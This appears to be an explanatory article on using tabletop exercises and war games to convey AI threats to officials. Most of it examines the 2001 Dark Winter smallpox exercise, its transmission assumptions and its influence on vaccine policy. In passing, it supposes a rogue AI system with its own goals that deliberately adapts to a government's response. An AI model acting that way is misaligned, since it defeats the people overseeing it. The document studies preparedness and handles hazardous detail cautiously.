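# Tabletop exercises and scenario simulations for conveying AI threats to officials

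## What a tabletop exercise is and what it can do for officials

A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion in which participants take roles and decide how to respond to a fictional crisis. Governments use the format to rehearse for epidemics, floods and attacks, and research organisations now use it for crises that artificial intelligence might cause. The participants sit in a room, usually for a few hours, hear what has happened, argue about what to do, and then hear what happened next. Nobody moves equipment or issues real orders. *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the US Federal Emergency Management Agency's doctrine for exercise planners, distinguishes this format from drills and full-scale exercises, in which crews and vehicles actually respond.

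### A crisis in two turns

In an invented example, twelve senior officials meet on a Monday morning as their country's security council. A company that builds large AI models has told the government that someone copied its most capable model on Friday night. Whoever has the copy can run it on their own machines, without the company's safeguards. The company does not know who took it and wants the government to keep quiet until the stock markets close. The scenario consists of these events and the assumptions behind them, which here are that the model can do much of a skilled hacker's work and that current law applies.

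The facilitator, who leads the discussion, plays the National Security Advisor. She presents the options her staff have drawn up and asks for a recommendation within forty minutes. The trade minister wants to respect the company's wishes, but the interior minister wants a public warning. After fifteen minutes, an assistant plays a mock news clip in which a reporter breaks the story. Organisers call new information introduced during play an inject. (FEMA's glossary uses the word for exercises with a live response, but organisers now also use it for tabletop exercises.) The council can no longer put the question off and decides to make a statement. This round of briefing, discussion and decision is called a turn.

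The second turn begins ten minutes later, but five days have passed in the scenario. Hospitals in two regions have lost access to their patient records, and analysts believe that the stolen model carried out most of the attack. The council quickly agrees that firms that rent out computing power should cut off suspicious customers. Then the facilitator asks who will sign the order. The interior minister assumes that he will, but the justice minister knows of no law that allows him to, and they spend the rest of the turn discussing whether he can.

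Some weeks later, the organisers send round an after-action report with their account of what happened and their recommendations. These might include an emergency power over data centres and a playbook setting out who does what if an AI model is stolen.

This was a discussion exercise because all twelve officials were on the same side and faced a prewritten scenario. The organisers could instead have had a second team play a rival government and let its choices decide what happened on the fifth day. In a rival-team game, teams play competing states or companies, and nobody knows the ending in advance. FEMA would call the first format a "tabletop exercise" and the second a "game", but organisers often use the terms more loosely.

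### Four purposes, and what success means for each

Whether that morning went well depends on why the organisers held it.

If the organisers want to persuade ministers that model theft is a serious threat, the exercise succeeds when it changes the ministers' judgement beyond the day itself and affects what they later decide or fund. Seeing ministers look shaken at the end of the second turn is weak evidence of that. An exercise can also persuade officials even when the organisers have exaggerated the threat, so it is worth checking separately whether the officials' new belief fits the evidence.

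When organisers run an exercise to find out what officials would need, the organisers are the ones who are supposed to learn. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes exercises of this kind at RAND, an American research organisation, on crises that might come with artificial general intelligence (AGI, a disputed term for AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks). The researchers recorded which judgements the players struggled to make, which capabilities they wished they had and which playbooks they found missing. Such an exercise succeeds if it yields a list that the organisers could not have written beforehand, even if no player changes their mind about anything.

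Officials can use a tabletop exercise to test an existing plan. FEMA expects such an exercise to end in recommended revisions, and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2020), has players discuss immediately after play whether the exercise met its objectives and what gaps need attention. The exercise succeeds if it finds a fault that is still easy to fix, or if it gives officials good reason to trust the plan. When an exercise goes smoothly, the plan may be sound or the scenario may have been too easy. For AI threats, there may not be a plan to test yet. Players in RAND's exercise said that the United States had neither done the thinking nor built the capabilities needed for a plan against the attack they faced.

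Finally, training should help participants do better in the next exercise or in a real crisis, by teaching them whom to call and what they may order. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) describe a game they ran at more than 30 events, partly to train AI developers and policy professionals and partly to explore possible futures. They report that satisfaction appeared high and that most players wanted to play again. This is weak evidence that the game trained them, because people also enjoy games that teach them nothing.

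These purposes call for different designs, so it is hard for one event to serve them all. An organiser who wants to alarm ministers will be inclined to write a crisis that gets worse whatever they do, but such a crisis is useless as a test because every plan would fail it. An organiser who wants to learn what ministers would ask for has to keep her own answers to herself, whereas a trainer has to supply answers. Avin and colleagues accept that a game may mix objectives, but they make choosing them the first step of the design.

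For all four purposes, influence is distinct from preparedness. Influence is a change in what officials believe, decide or fund that would not have happened without the exercise. Preparedness consists of the plans, staff, supplies and authority that are in place before a crisis and that someone can use during it. An exercise may have influence without improving preparedness, as when an alarmed minister wins money for a task force that has no power to order anything. Preparedness may also improve without the exercise's influence, as when a ministry gains a useful emergency power that its lawyers were already drafting. FEMA defines preparedness more broadly, as a continuous cycle of planning, training, exercising and correcting. The claim that exercises improve preparedness could be false under the narrower definition, but it is nearly impossible to refute under FEMA's, because holding an exercise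 already counts as part of being prepared.

### From Cold War games to biodefence

All these formats descend from the war game, which Avin and colleagues trace to Prussia in the late eighteenth century. In the 1950s RAND adapted it to diplomacy. Goldhamer and Speier (1959) wrote in *Some Observations on Political Gaming* that RAND's Social Science Division had spent the previous five years developing "political gaming" as a way to study foreign affairs. They discussed three benefits: the games educated the players, tested a strategy before it faced real events, and pointed to problems that needed more research. These correspond fairly closely to training, testing and finding out. The three don't include persuading a government that a danger was real, perhaps because hardly anyone in Washington then needed persuading about the Soviet Union.

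The most famous result claimed for these games is the hotline between the American and Soviet leaders. RAND's *a focus on gaming for research*, a brochure on its own methods, traces the idea to a 1961 RAND game. But RAND has an interest in claiming credit, and people outside the game may also have been discussing the idea.

After the Cold War, RAND developed the method that its AI exercises still follow. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) used it to explore the spread of nuclear weapons for the US Air Force. More than 200 people took part, including military officers, congressional staff, analysts and journalists. In groups of six to twelve, they acted as advisers to the president. They started on "the day of" a critical change, such as a new nuclear power making threats, and moved on to "the day after" someone had used a nuclear weapon. Then they went back to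 "the day before", months or years earlier, and asked what policy could have prevented or softened the crisis. At each step they wrote the president a decision memo.

The researchers had considered other ways to learn what people in Washington thought. A literature review would have reached only people who publish, interviews would have taken too long, and the answers to a questionnaire would have depended too much on its wording. They also considered a two-sided game, with one team playing the new nuclear power. But each game might have taken a different course, which would have made it hard to compare the strategies of different groups, and running it would have distracted the researchers from watching the players. They scripted the adversary's actions instead.

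Two years later RAND applied the same method to a threat that officials barely knew. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes an exercise about a fictional conflict with Iran in which the attacks came through computer networks. RAND ran it six times between January and June 1995, with senior security officials and people from the telecommunications and information industries. As with AI today, the subject was new and technically complex, private firms were building most of the infrastructure, and in a crisis the government might not know who was attacking or even whether an attack was under way. Molander and colleagues thought the method particularly useful for giving policymakers a quick basic education. They also noticed that the general view of how big the problem was shifted during play in almost every run. They compared this to their own experience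 of finding more hard problems without solutions as they spent more time on the subject. This is only an early hint that playing changes minds, because the people who ran the exercises also judged the shift, and spending the same hours reading might have produced it too.

Biodefence took up the format next, with persuasion now openly among the aims. In *Unprepared*, the sociologist Andrew Lakoff traces the format from RAND's political exercises of the 1960s, through the crisis simulations of the 1980s at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, to Dark Winter, a smallpox exercise held in June 2001. Much of the structure survived, including the controllers who briefed the players while posing as their assistants, but Lakoff argues that the strategising enemy had gone. The older exercises asked players to read and manage an opponent's intentions. In Dark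 Winter, terrorists had released the virus before play began, so the attack could not be deterred, and the players turned their attention to their own country's weaknesses: too little vaccine, poor information and no agreed plan. Lakoff compares Dark Winter with the exercises of the 1960s and 1980s, but the "Day After" exercises show that the change came in two stages. The opposing team had disappeared by 1993, and in 2001 the opponent stopped being the central problem.

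An AI crisis fits neither pattern neatly. Like an epidemic, it would expose missing plans and unclear powers. But a hostile state might be behind it, and an AI system acting on its own, unlike a virus, might deliberately adapt to the government's response. Smith and colleagues found that their players asked both whether China was involved and what goals a rogue AI system might have.

### Why taking part might do more than a briefing

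The biodefence advocates of the late 1990s first tried warnings. Lakoff gives several reasons why these did not move officials to act. Bioterrorism had to compete with nuclear proliferation, the millennium bug and the rise of China to replace the Soviet threat. Defence strategists were not used to treating disease as a security matter. Above all, a mass biological attack had never happened, so the advocates could speak only of what *would* happen, and many security officials did not find the threat credible. Anyone warning of an AI crisis larger than any so far has the same difficulty.

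In an exercise, an official has to say in front of her colleagues what she would do, whereas at a briefing she can ask a good question and leave the matter for a later meeting. She may never have had to think about the choice before. The time pressure also shows her which facts she would want within the hour and cannot get. She may also run into the limits of her own authority. An AI expert can describe a stolen model well without knowing which minister may shut down a data centre. Even experienced players can disagree about who should have authority. Lakoff recounts that players in the Dark Winter exercise quarrelled over whether the president should take command of the National Guard from the states.

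This is the organisers' case for exercises, and it is plausible but remains a hypothesis. Avin and colleagues cite experiments by Green, Graefe and Armstrong in which both experts and novices were poor at predicting decisions in a conflict when they only imagined themselves in the other party's position. Groups that acted out the roles did much better. So interaction can bring out things that a person thinking alone will miss. However, the experiments tested forecasting, and don't show whether a minister who has played through a crisis will fund anything afterwards. The same survey also covers research in which role-players tended to interpret identical briefing material in line with their assigned role. An official who spends a morning playing a hawkish defence minister may keep some of that outlook afterwards.

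Any change of mind may also have other explanations. Officials who accept an invitation to an AI exercise may already be worried. They may be responding to the eminent people across the table, or to half a day of uninterrupted attention to one subject. To credit the exercise itself, one would want to compare the players with similar officials who were briefed on the same facts for the same number of hours.

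### The information hazard

Taking part has this effect only if the players find the scenario believable, which often depends on detail, and some details are dangerous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for a risk arising from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. In a scenario, the hazard lies mainly in operational details that would help someone carry out an attack, rather than in information about the attack's effects or the possible responses.

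The invented theft contains almost no technical detail. The players learn that hospitals have lost their records and that nobody can sign the order, but not how the thieves got in or what the model did inside the hospital networks. No decision in either turn depends on knowing this. Smith and colleagues likewise described a cyberattack to their players mainly in terms of deaths and failing infrastructure.

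This does not remove the difficulty. A participant with technical knowledge will ask how the thieves managed it, and refusing to explain is a poor response to someone who already suspects that the organisers made the threat up. A scenario that is too vague may therefore leave officials where the warnings of the 1990s left them. Too much detail may instruct attackers, and even a scenario without instructions can draw their attention to a target they had not considered.

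Sensitive material can also come from the players. Those in RAND's exercise wanted to know which critical infrastructure was most vulnerable, so that they could take it offline first. That is a sensible request from a government preparing its defences, but an attacker would want the same list. An exercise that identifies what officials need may therefore produce information more hazardous than anything in its scenario, and the organisers then have to decide how much of it to put in the after-action report.

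## Dark Winter, from its design to the smallpox vaccination programme

Dark Winter simulated a smallpox attack on the United States. It took place at Andrews Air Force Base, outside Washington, on 22 and 23 June 2001, less than three months before the attacks of 11 September. By spring 2002 the federal government had ordered more than 200 million doses of smallpox vaccine, and in early 2003 it set out to vaccinate about half a million health workers, although the virus survived only in laboratories. The designers had wanted to provoke action, but the exercise may not have caused these decisions. Their script is public and shows how much they had decided before play began.

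### Designers and players

John Hamre, who ran the Center for Strategic and International Studies, had the idea of asking former senior officials to respond to a simulated biological attack. According to the organisers' own page, the Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*, four people designed and wrote the exercise: Tara O'Toole and Thomas Inglesby, physicians at the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, and Randy Larsen and Mark DeMier of ANSER, a research institute. The Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism in Oklahoma City paid for the exercise, and the fictional outbreak begins in that city.

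O'Toole had already given a similar warning in *Smallpox* (1999), which told the story of an attack on an invented city of 2.5 million people, starting with a visit by the vice president. She hoped readers would review whether their institutions could cope. In Dark Winter, participants had to act in such a story.

Twelve current and former senior officials played the National Security Council, according to *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby, 2002), though the organisers' page counts fourteen participants. Sam Nunn, a former senator who had chaired the Armed Services Committee, played the president. James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, played the CIA director, and Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma, played himself. Lakoff writes that they were cast because they knew how officials would really behave and because serving officials would be likely to believe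 them afterwards. Five working journalists also took part and questioned the president at a press conference.

Pitt Med, the magazine of the University of Pittsburgh's medical school, describes a long table at the centre of an indoor amphitheatre, lit like a Broadway stage, with several dozen observers watching from the dark. According to the script, the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense's *Dark Winter* (2001), the players got their news from controllers' briefings, newspaper summaries and video news clips. Individual players also received memos. The attorney general got a summary of emergency powers, the CIA director got reports on Iraq and China, and the secretary of state got a list of other countries' vaccine stocks, so each had to decide what to share. O'Toole, one of the designers, played the chair of the committee that presented both the state of the epidemic and the options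 for dealing with it, which gave her a good deal of control over which choices the council considered.

### Three meetings in two weeks

In the scenario, the first meeting took place on the evening of 9 December 2002. The council had planned to discuss Iraqi troops on the Kuwaiti border. Instead, the national security advisor showed a local television report from Oklahoma City, and Nunn announced that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had confirmed smallpox there. The briefers reported 20 confirmed and 30 suspected cases in Oklahoma, Georgia and Pennsylvania. They estimated that the virus had been released around 1 December. The country had 12 million doses of vaccine. Keating wanted to go before the cameras and promise a dose to each of Oklahoma's 3.5 million people within 72 hours.

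O'Toole's committee offered three options, each of which set aside 2.5 million doses for the armed forces. Vaccinating only patients' contacts and key staff would leave 8.9 million doses. Vaccinating everyone in the three affected cities would leave 6.1 million, and sending a share to every state as well would leave 1.4 million. In another clip, shown while the council deliberated, an expert on cable television explained the shortage and said, "It means this could be a very dark winter in America," which gave the exercise its name.

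The script does not record what the players decided. *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (CIDRAP News, 2002) summarises their decisions from O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby's paper. The players chose to tell the public everything and to concentrate vaccine on contacts and on health and safety workers in the affected states, which epidemiologists call ring vaccination. They also reserved some for the military, which they estimated would need about a million doses.

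By the second meeting, on 15 December, there were 2,000 cases in 15 states, 300 people had died, and only 1.25 million vaccine doses remained. In the news summaries, a riot at a vaccination site in Philadelphia had killed two people, and police in riot gear had pushed back a mother with a toddler as she begged for vaccine. The secretary of state was in hospital. The national security advisor read out a statement from the governor of Texas, who had closed the state's border with Oklahoma to anyone without proof of vaccination. The attorney general's memo was little help, since the health secretary had the power to issue federal quarantine rules but had never used it. The council ordered a crash programme to make vaccine and accepted an offer of doses from Russia.

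At the third meeting, on 22 December, there were 16,000 cases in 25 states and more in ten other countries (fifteen, according to the organisers' page). A thousand people had died, 200 of them from the vaccine itself, and there was no vaccine left. American factories could make 12 million doses a month, but not for another four weeks. A poll found that 48 per cent of Americans thought the president should consider using nuclear weapons against any nation responsible for the attack. O'Toole showed a chart on which total cases rose from 3,000 in mid-December to 3 million by 6 February, with a million deaths. In her notes for that slide, she called the numbers "highly speculative". Half an hour before the end, three newspapers received anonymous letters threatening more attacks unless American forces left Saudi Arabia and the Persian Gulf. The exercise stopped there, and the players went into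 a debriefing.

The players learned very little about the attack. They never found out for certain who was behind it, and the briefers offered only one guess about the method. One memo from the second meeting went further, comparing smallpox with agents that a domestic group could obtain more easily, to explain why such a group could not have carried out the attack. None of the players' decisions depended on this comparison, and the organisers could have cut it without making the story less believable.

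### Why ten new infections per case

The figure of 3 million follows from the designers' assumptions that 3,000 people caught smallpox in three shopping malls and that each patient would infect ten more. CIDRAP News confirms both numbers from the paper. If every case infects R other people throughout the epidemic, generation g has 3,000 × R^(g−1) new cases. With R at 10, the second generation has 30,000 cases, the third 300,000 and the fourth 3 million.

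The designers examined 34 outbreaks in Europe between 1958 and 1973 to find a value for R. Historical rates varied widely with local circumstances, and Lakoff writes that the designers took the Yugoslav outbreak of 1972 as their model because its rate, though not the most likely, would yield a cascading crisis. In their paper they said that the assumptions "were not intended to be definitive mathematical predictors or models", but the players heard no such qualification about the rate. O'Toole's slide for the first meeting gave the historical figure as 13 to 20 infections per case, higher than the number the designers were using, and the script contains no lower estimate.

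Lower estimates of smallpox transmission were available. Two years before the exercise, an Institute of Medicine report stated that a patient "seldom infected as many as five other persons", even in the seasons when smallpox spread best. A few months after the exercise, *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon* (Meltzer, Damon and colleagues, 2001) assumed a transmission rate of 3 in a CDC model. J. Michael Lane, who had directed the CDC's smallpox eradication programme, told Scientific American in *Uncertain Threat* that patients rarely infected more than two or three people, if any. He explained that they became infectious only once they had symptoms, when most felt too ill to leave their beds. He called it "totally unrealistic" to assume that nobody would isolate them effectively.

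The most systematic comparison, *Transmission Patterns of Smallpox* (Bhatnagar, Stoto and colleagues, 2006), reviewed 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America after the Second World War. The first patients infected a median of two people each, and most outbreaks ended with fewer than five cases. But the number a first patient infected ranged from 0 to 38, so a rate of 10 had precedents.

The designers' side can also point out that these outbreaks are an imperfect guide, because many Europeans of the 1960s had been vaccinated, whereas the designers estimated that only a fifth of Americans were still immune in 2001. HealthDay's *Predicting a potential terrorist threat* reports modelling that allowed for low immunity and put the early transmission rate as high as 12, falling to 6 once health authorities recognised the disease. Weiss, Weiss and colleagues (2004), in *Rethinking Smallpox*, added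 that an attacker might release the virus as an aerosol or alter it, which would make natural outbreaks a poor precedent. Inglesby and O'Toole helped to edit the journal section in which that article appeared. Barrett (2006), in *Dark Winter and the Spring of 1972*, cites an outbreak that is some evidence against the argument from immunity, because smallpox spread at a modest rate, mostly through close contact, in a largely unvaccinated population in south-eastern Nigeria.

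The Yugoslav outbreak supports a transmission rate of 10 for only one generation. In Barrett's account, a pilgrim who had returned from Mecca infected 11 people, and the next generation had 142 cases, or about 13 for each of the 11. The outbreak had 174 cases in total (Ristanovic, Gligic and colleagues give 175, with 35 deaths), which leaves only about 20 later cases, or about one for every seven of the 142. By then the government had isolated suspected cases, sealed off villages and begun to vaccinate the entire country.

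Yugoslavia began with about as much vaccine per person as the United States had in the scenario. It had a million doses for 21 million people, or one for every 21, while the United States had 12 million for about 280 million, or one for every 23. Yugoslavia made up the shortage with imports. The Dark Winter designers allowed the players only half a million doses from Britain and 4 million from Russia, and assumed that the whole world held only 60 million. That was reasonable in 2001, since hardly anyone was still making the vaccine. However, it means that the designers based the speed of the spread on Yugoslavia's outbreak without giving the players enough vaccine to stop it as Yugoslavia had.

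Later smallpox exercises used much lower transmission rates. In one for European and American leaders, whose papers the Center for Health Security (2022) hosts, each of the first patients infected three people, and each of those infected an average of 0.25 people once control measures took effect. *Bioterror game finds nations reticent to share smallpox vaccine post-attack* (Relias Media) quotes an organiser of a later smallpox exercise, also with a rate of 3, who said that they had tried hard to be conservative.

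The table applies these rates to Dark Winter's 3,000 first cases and gives the number of new cases in each generation.

| New infections per case | First generation | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 12 at first, then 6 | 3,000 | 36,000 | 216,000 | 1,296,000 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 9,000 | 27,000 | 81,000 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 12,000 | 24,000 |
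| 3 at first, then 0.25 | 3,000 | 9,000 | 2,250 | about 560 |

Changing the rate from 10 to 3 makes the fourth generation 37 times smaller, but the epidemic still grows very large if nothing is done. In a table from the CDC model, *Estimates of cumulative total smallpox cases after 365 days without any interventions*, 1,000 first cases at a rate of 3 become about 450,000 within 90 days and 222 million within 180. (The total exceeds the world's population by the end of the year because the model assumes an unlimited supply of people to infect.) The lower rate does give the government more time. New vaccine was due in the second half of January, around the end of the third generation, when there would have been 300,000 new patients at a rate of 10 and 27,000 at a rate of 3. Meltzer and colleagues calculated that at a rate of 3 quarantine alone could stop an outbreak of 100 first cases, if health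 workers removed at least half of the people with visible symptoms each day. So the choice of rate largely determined whether the players would come away wanting better contact tracing or vaccine for everybody.

### A crisis the players could not win

Lakoff argues that no decision could have averted disaster in Dark Winter. But O'Toole and colleagues write that they worked the players' decisions into the scenario as far as they could, so that key decisions affected the outcome. Judging by the vaccine figures in the script, both accounts seem partly true.

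The players had chosen the option that used the least vaccine, which was supposed to leave 8.9 million doses. Six days later they had 1.25 million, slightly less than the most lavish option would have left. According to the briefing for the second meeting, doses went only to contacts, essential staff and the military for two days, as the council had decided. Then political pressure grew, and the government sent a million doses to each of the first three states and half a million to each of twelve more. O'Toole had warned on her slide that her estimates left out any new states, and a real president might well give way too. But this happened between meetings, when the players could not resist it, and their decision changed the story for only two days, with no visible effect on how it ended.

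The 3 million cases also depended on conditions that later coverage left out. CIDRAP News reports that the experts who advised the council expected to contain the epidemic. They offered the 3 million as the worst case, in which no more vaccine became available and the government could not carry out broad containment measures. In the script, new vaccine arrived before the fourth generation was over. Two years later Scientific American described Dark Winter simply as predicting up to 3 million infections and a million deaths.

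The organisers never claimed to be testing a plan. Lakoff quotes their aim, which was to make senior national security experts more aware of the threat from biological weapons and "to catalyze actions that would improve prevention and response strategies". Even Barrett, one of the exercise's sharper critics, accepts that people preparing for an attack have good reason to study the worst case. This is a fair defence of an exercise meant to persuade, but it also means that the players' defeat is not evidence that the country would lose in a real attack.

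Some of the problems the players faced did not depend on the transmission rate. The health secretary had in fact issued no federal quarantine rules, and few of the players knew anything about epidemics. But the designers already knew about most of the problems, and Lakoff shows that they built the exercise to draw attention to them. O'Toole and colleagues later listed the vaccine shortage among their lessons, although it was one of their own premises. The players did surprise at least one organiser, Hamre. He told Congress that he had expected to spend the time on the machinery of government, but that they had ended up asking how to save democracy in America.

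Barrett's main objection is that the Dark Winter designers left conditions in Kosovo out of the Yugoslav case. Kosovo had 5 per cent of Yugoslavia's population and 71 per cent of its smallpox cases. Its people, mostly ethnic Albanians, had fewer clinics and worse roads than the rest of the country and a long history of mistreatment by the Serbian majority. Village surveys found that up to 30 per cent of Kosovo's people had never been vaccinated. When the outbreak began, the government sent 65 vaccination teams, 40 of them made up of regular soldiers, few of whom spoke Albanian or knew how to vaccinate properly. Ring vaccination failed largely because people did not trust the teams enough to name their contacts, and some believed the vaccine was part of a plot to exterminate them. Barrett argues that the designers assumed every American was equally likely to infect every other, and made the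 supply of vaccine the limiting factor.

The script's news reports do include rumours that poor neighbourhoods were going without vaccine, and one memo warns that the authorities were more likely to isolate poor people and people of colour. But in the scenario, the epidemic causes distrust, and distrust never affects who catches smallpox or how fast it spreads, as it did in Kosovo. Including these effects would have given the players a reason to ask for clinics and local health workers before an attack, as well as more doses.

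### From the stage to the vice president

The players took their message to Congress within a month. On 23 July 2001 Nunn told a House hearing that the exercise had been only a test, but that "our lack of preparation is a real emergency". The organisers had made a video from the mock news clips, and Hamre warned the committee chairman that it was unpleasant and had "frightening qualities of being real". Afterwards the chairman said he had felt as if he were in the middle of a film. He said he had asked his staff how the government finally got the epidemic under control, and they told him that it had not. Lakoff points out that the designers had built that outcome into the exercise.

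Dark Winter had little recorded effect through the summer. Pitt Med reports that relatively few people heard about the exercise at first, and that most who did were not very alarmed. After 11 September, Vice President Dick Cheney watched the tapes and asked for a briefing. Tom Ridge, who became the president's homeland security adviser that autumn, also received a briefing, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld later mentioned Dark Winter several times.

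None of these three men had played. They had watched a video and listened to experts, the methods an exercise is supposed to improve on. If Dark Winter changed American policy through them, it did so through a persuasive briefing based on an exercise. The twelve players may have made that briefing more persuasive, because a former senator describing his own helplessness is more convincing than a physician with slides. But the case provides little evidence on whether playing persuades people in power, since almost all the players had already left office.

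The boldest claim about the exercise comes from the same Pitt Med article, which says that after O'Toole and others briefed Cheney in September 2001, "new vaccine was ordered within the week". The article states this without quoting O'Toole or citing any document, and the university that publishes the magazine had just recruited her and her whole staff. Barrett also writes that briefings for the vice president and the national security advisor brought support for a national vaccination campaign, but his only source is SourceWatch, a wiki.

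The government had started buying smallpox vaccine well before Dark Winter. A slide for the first meeting mentions a CDC contract for 40 million doses, with deliveries from 2004. That contract, with the company that became Acambis, dates from 2000, so the exercise cannot have caused it. By March 2002 Acambis had contracts for 209 million doses, according to CIDRAP News, and federal officials hoped to stretch the old stock by diluting it. At most, then, the exercise led the government to buy more vaccine and to buy it faster. The largest single order, for 155 million doses, came at the end of November 2001, about two months after Cheney's briefing. Between the briefing and the order, anthrax sent through the post killed five people. Officials may have started work on an order within a week of the briefing, but the magazine claimed more than that.

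It is also possible that the autumn's events alone would have led to the same orders. Lakoff describes a 1999 meeting at which government biodefence experts all agreed that smallpox was the main biological threat because of the damage it could do. D. A. Henderson, who had led the worldwide eradication of smallpox and founded the Hopkins centre, went on to advise the health secretary. With him as an adviser, a frightened administration probably would not have needed a video to learn that the country was short of smallpox vaccine.

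The exercise probably contributed to the programme. After one surprise attack, the government was looking for the next, and Dark Winter gave it a specific disease, a specific shortage and well-known people who could describe both. That may have brought the orders forward or made them larger, though nobody has shown by how much. The later discussion of measurement covers methods that could separate the exercise's effect from that of everything else that autumn.

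### The vaccination campaign of 2003

In December 2002 President George W. Bush announced that the government would start vaccinating people before any attack. Scientific American reports that the plan was based partly on mock scenarios and mathematical models, and that it aimed to vaccinate 10.5 million volunteers in phases. The first phase was meant to cover about 500,000 health workers, who would look after the first patients and vaccinate everyone else. By the end of 2003 roughly 39,000 of them, or about 8 per cent, had volunteered.

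Vaccinations began in January 2003. By the end of March, doctors had reported inflammation around the heart and several heart attacks, some fatal, among recently vaccinated people. Investigators concluded that the vaccine could cause the inflammation. They could not establish that it had caused the heart attacks, but the CDC advised people with heart disease not to take it. Health workers and their unions were asking who would pay if the vaccine injured someone, or if a vaccinated nurse infected a patient. The programme had started without a compensation fund, and Congress did not create one until April. An Institute of Medicine committee that had advised the CDC on the programme concluded in 2005 that the government had never adequately explained its reasons for the policy to the people it was asking to volunteer.

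Dark Winter had not prepared anyone for this. In the exercise, crowds fought to reach vaccination sites because they saw people dying on television. In 2003 there were no cases, and the government was asking healthy nurses to accept a small risk as a precaution against an attack whose likelihood it could not state. The players had spent two days deciding how to ration vaccine and never had to persuade anyone to take it. The script did include warnings about side effects, and the vaccine had caused 200 of the thousand deaths reported at the third meeting, but such a risk is easier to accept during an epidemic than when there are no cases.

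The exercise's connection to the campaign is about as strong as its connection to the stockpile. Nunn had told Congress that emergency workers would need vaccination well before an attack, because nobody could expect them to expose themselves and their families to smallpox. The first phase of the campaign rested on similar reasoning. Rumsfeld, who kept citing Dark Winter, was in the cabinet of the president who adopted the plan. The exercise's high assumed transmission rate also strengthened the case for the campaign, since at 10 infections per case a government has little time to vaccinate its nurses after the first patient appears. Lane, who thought the rate far too high, wanted to vaccinate only about 40,000 emergency workers in advance and then the contacts of any actual patient. The campaign ended up vaccinating close to that number, though not by design.

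There is again a strong rival explanation, in this case fear of Iraq. The announcement came three months before the United States invaded, when the administration was telling the public that Iraq had biological weapons. The effects of that fear and of the exercise are hard to separate, because the designers had written the same suspicion into their script. It included reports of a former Soviet smallpox expert working in Iraq, a mysterious exclusion zone around an Iraqi laboratory, and finally a defector, whom the briefers called highly credible, who blamed Iraq for the attack. Barrett thinks that this tied the exercise to a political agenda and risked discrediting its other lessons once the suspicion proved false. Although the designers did not invent the fear of Iraq, they gave senior officials a vivid picture of what Iraq might do with smallpox, and some of those officials were soon deciding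 on both a war and a vaccination campaign.

Advocates who cite Cheney's briefing to credit Dark Winter with the stockpile cannot easily deny that it also led to the vaccination campaign, since the evidence for both is mainly who had seen the video and when they acted. A more modest position is that the exercise added to the demand for protection against smallpox, while other people and events decided what form that protection took. It would then deserve a small share of both the credit for the stockpile and the blame for the campaign.

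The stockpile improved preparedness more clearly than the vaccination campaign did. Pitt Med put the stockpile at 300 million doses a few years later, and those doses would be useful in an outbreak whatever the true transmission rate. The campaign vaccinated far fewer health workers than the government had said it needed, and it took up the time of local health departments that were already stretched. Barrett cites a survey of 539 local public health agencies in which 53 per cent said bioterrorism work had diverted significant resources from services such as prenatal care and school immunisation. The players had asked in their testimony for stronger public health services as well as more vaccine. Barrett finds that these requests had little influence on federal decisions compared with the alarm the exercise had raised.

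## Choosing the purpose, the players and the type of game

In Dark Winter, all the players were on one side and the designers scripted everything else. Someone planning an exercise on AI can do the same or run a rival-team game, in which other players decide what the company or the foreign government does. The right choice depends on the purpose, and so does the list of people to invite, since the people who can test a plan often can't fund a new one.

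### One table or rival teams

In the fictional theft of an AI model, the organisers scripted the company's request that ministers keep quiet until the stock markets closed, and the ministers could only respond to it. In a rival-team game, two or three people would play the company's executives. They might decide not to tell the government about the theft at all, or offer to help trace the stolen copy in return for protection from lawsuits. The ministers would learn how hard it is to bargain with people whose goals differ from their own. But they might spend the whole session bargaining and never discover that nobody can sign the order to cut off suspicious customers.

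A discussion exercise therefore suits an organiser who knows which question she wants officials to answer. She can put it to several groups and compare their answers, as RAND could after running one of its AGI scenarios four times. If she wants officials to see how the choices of states and companies affect one another, including in ways she has not foreseen, she needs rival teams. She will also need to run many games before she can rely much on any pattern in the results.

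Intelligence Rising, the best-documented rival-team game on AI, takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Ross Gruetzemacher, one of its creators, told Axios that his team had spent a lot of time trying to shorten it and that "it just doesn't work", although an abbreviated version takes about three hours. A discussion exercise is easier to fit into a minister's schedule. RAND promotes its own exercises as portable and time-efficient in *"Day After" AGI Games*.

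Organisers do most of the work for a discussion exercise before the day. The rules of a rival-team game can be reused, but at every session someone has to judge each move as it happens. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, note that judging moves is hard when the game covers AI research, business strategy and relations between great powers. They also describe full-scale war games, which model rivalry in more detail but take several days to play and from months to more than a year to plan.

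| | Discussion exercise | Rival-team game |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A few hours | Four to five hours for Intelligence Rising, about three in its short version |
| Preparation | Mostly writing the scenario and injects | Long development of rules, which organisers can reuse, and a facilitator able to judge any move |
| Players | About 6 to 12 at one table | Usually 8 to 12 in teams of two or three, but 20 to 60 at conferences |
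| Realism of competition | Low, because the organisers script the rivals | Higher, because players try to outwit each other, though only as well as they understand their roles |
| Repeatability | High, because every group faces the same events | Low, because each game takes its own course |
| What officials can learn | Who has authority, and which facts and plans are missing | Why rivals race, keep secrets and break agreements |

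### How Intelligence Rising works

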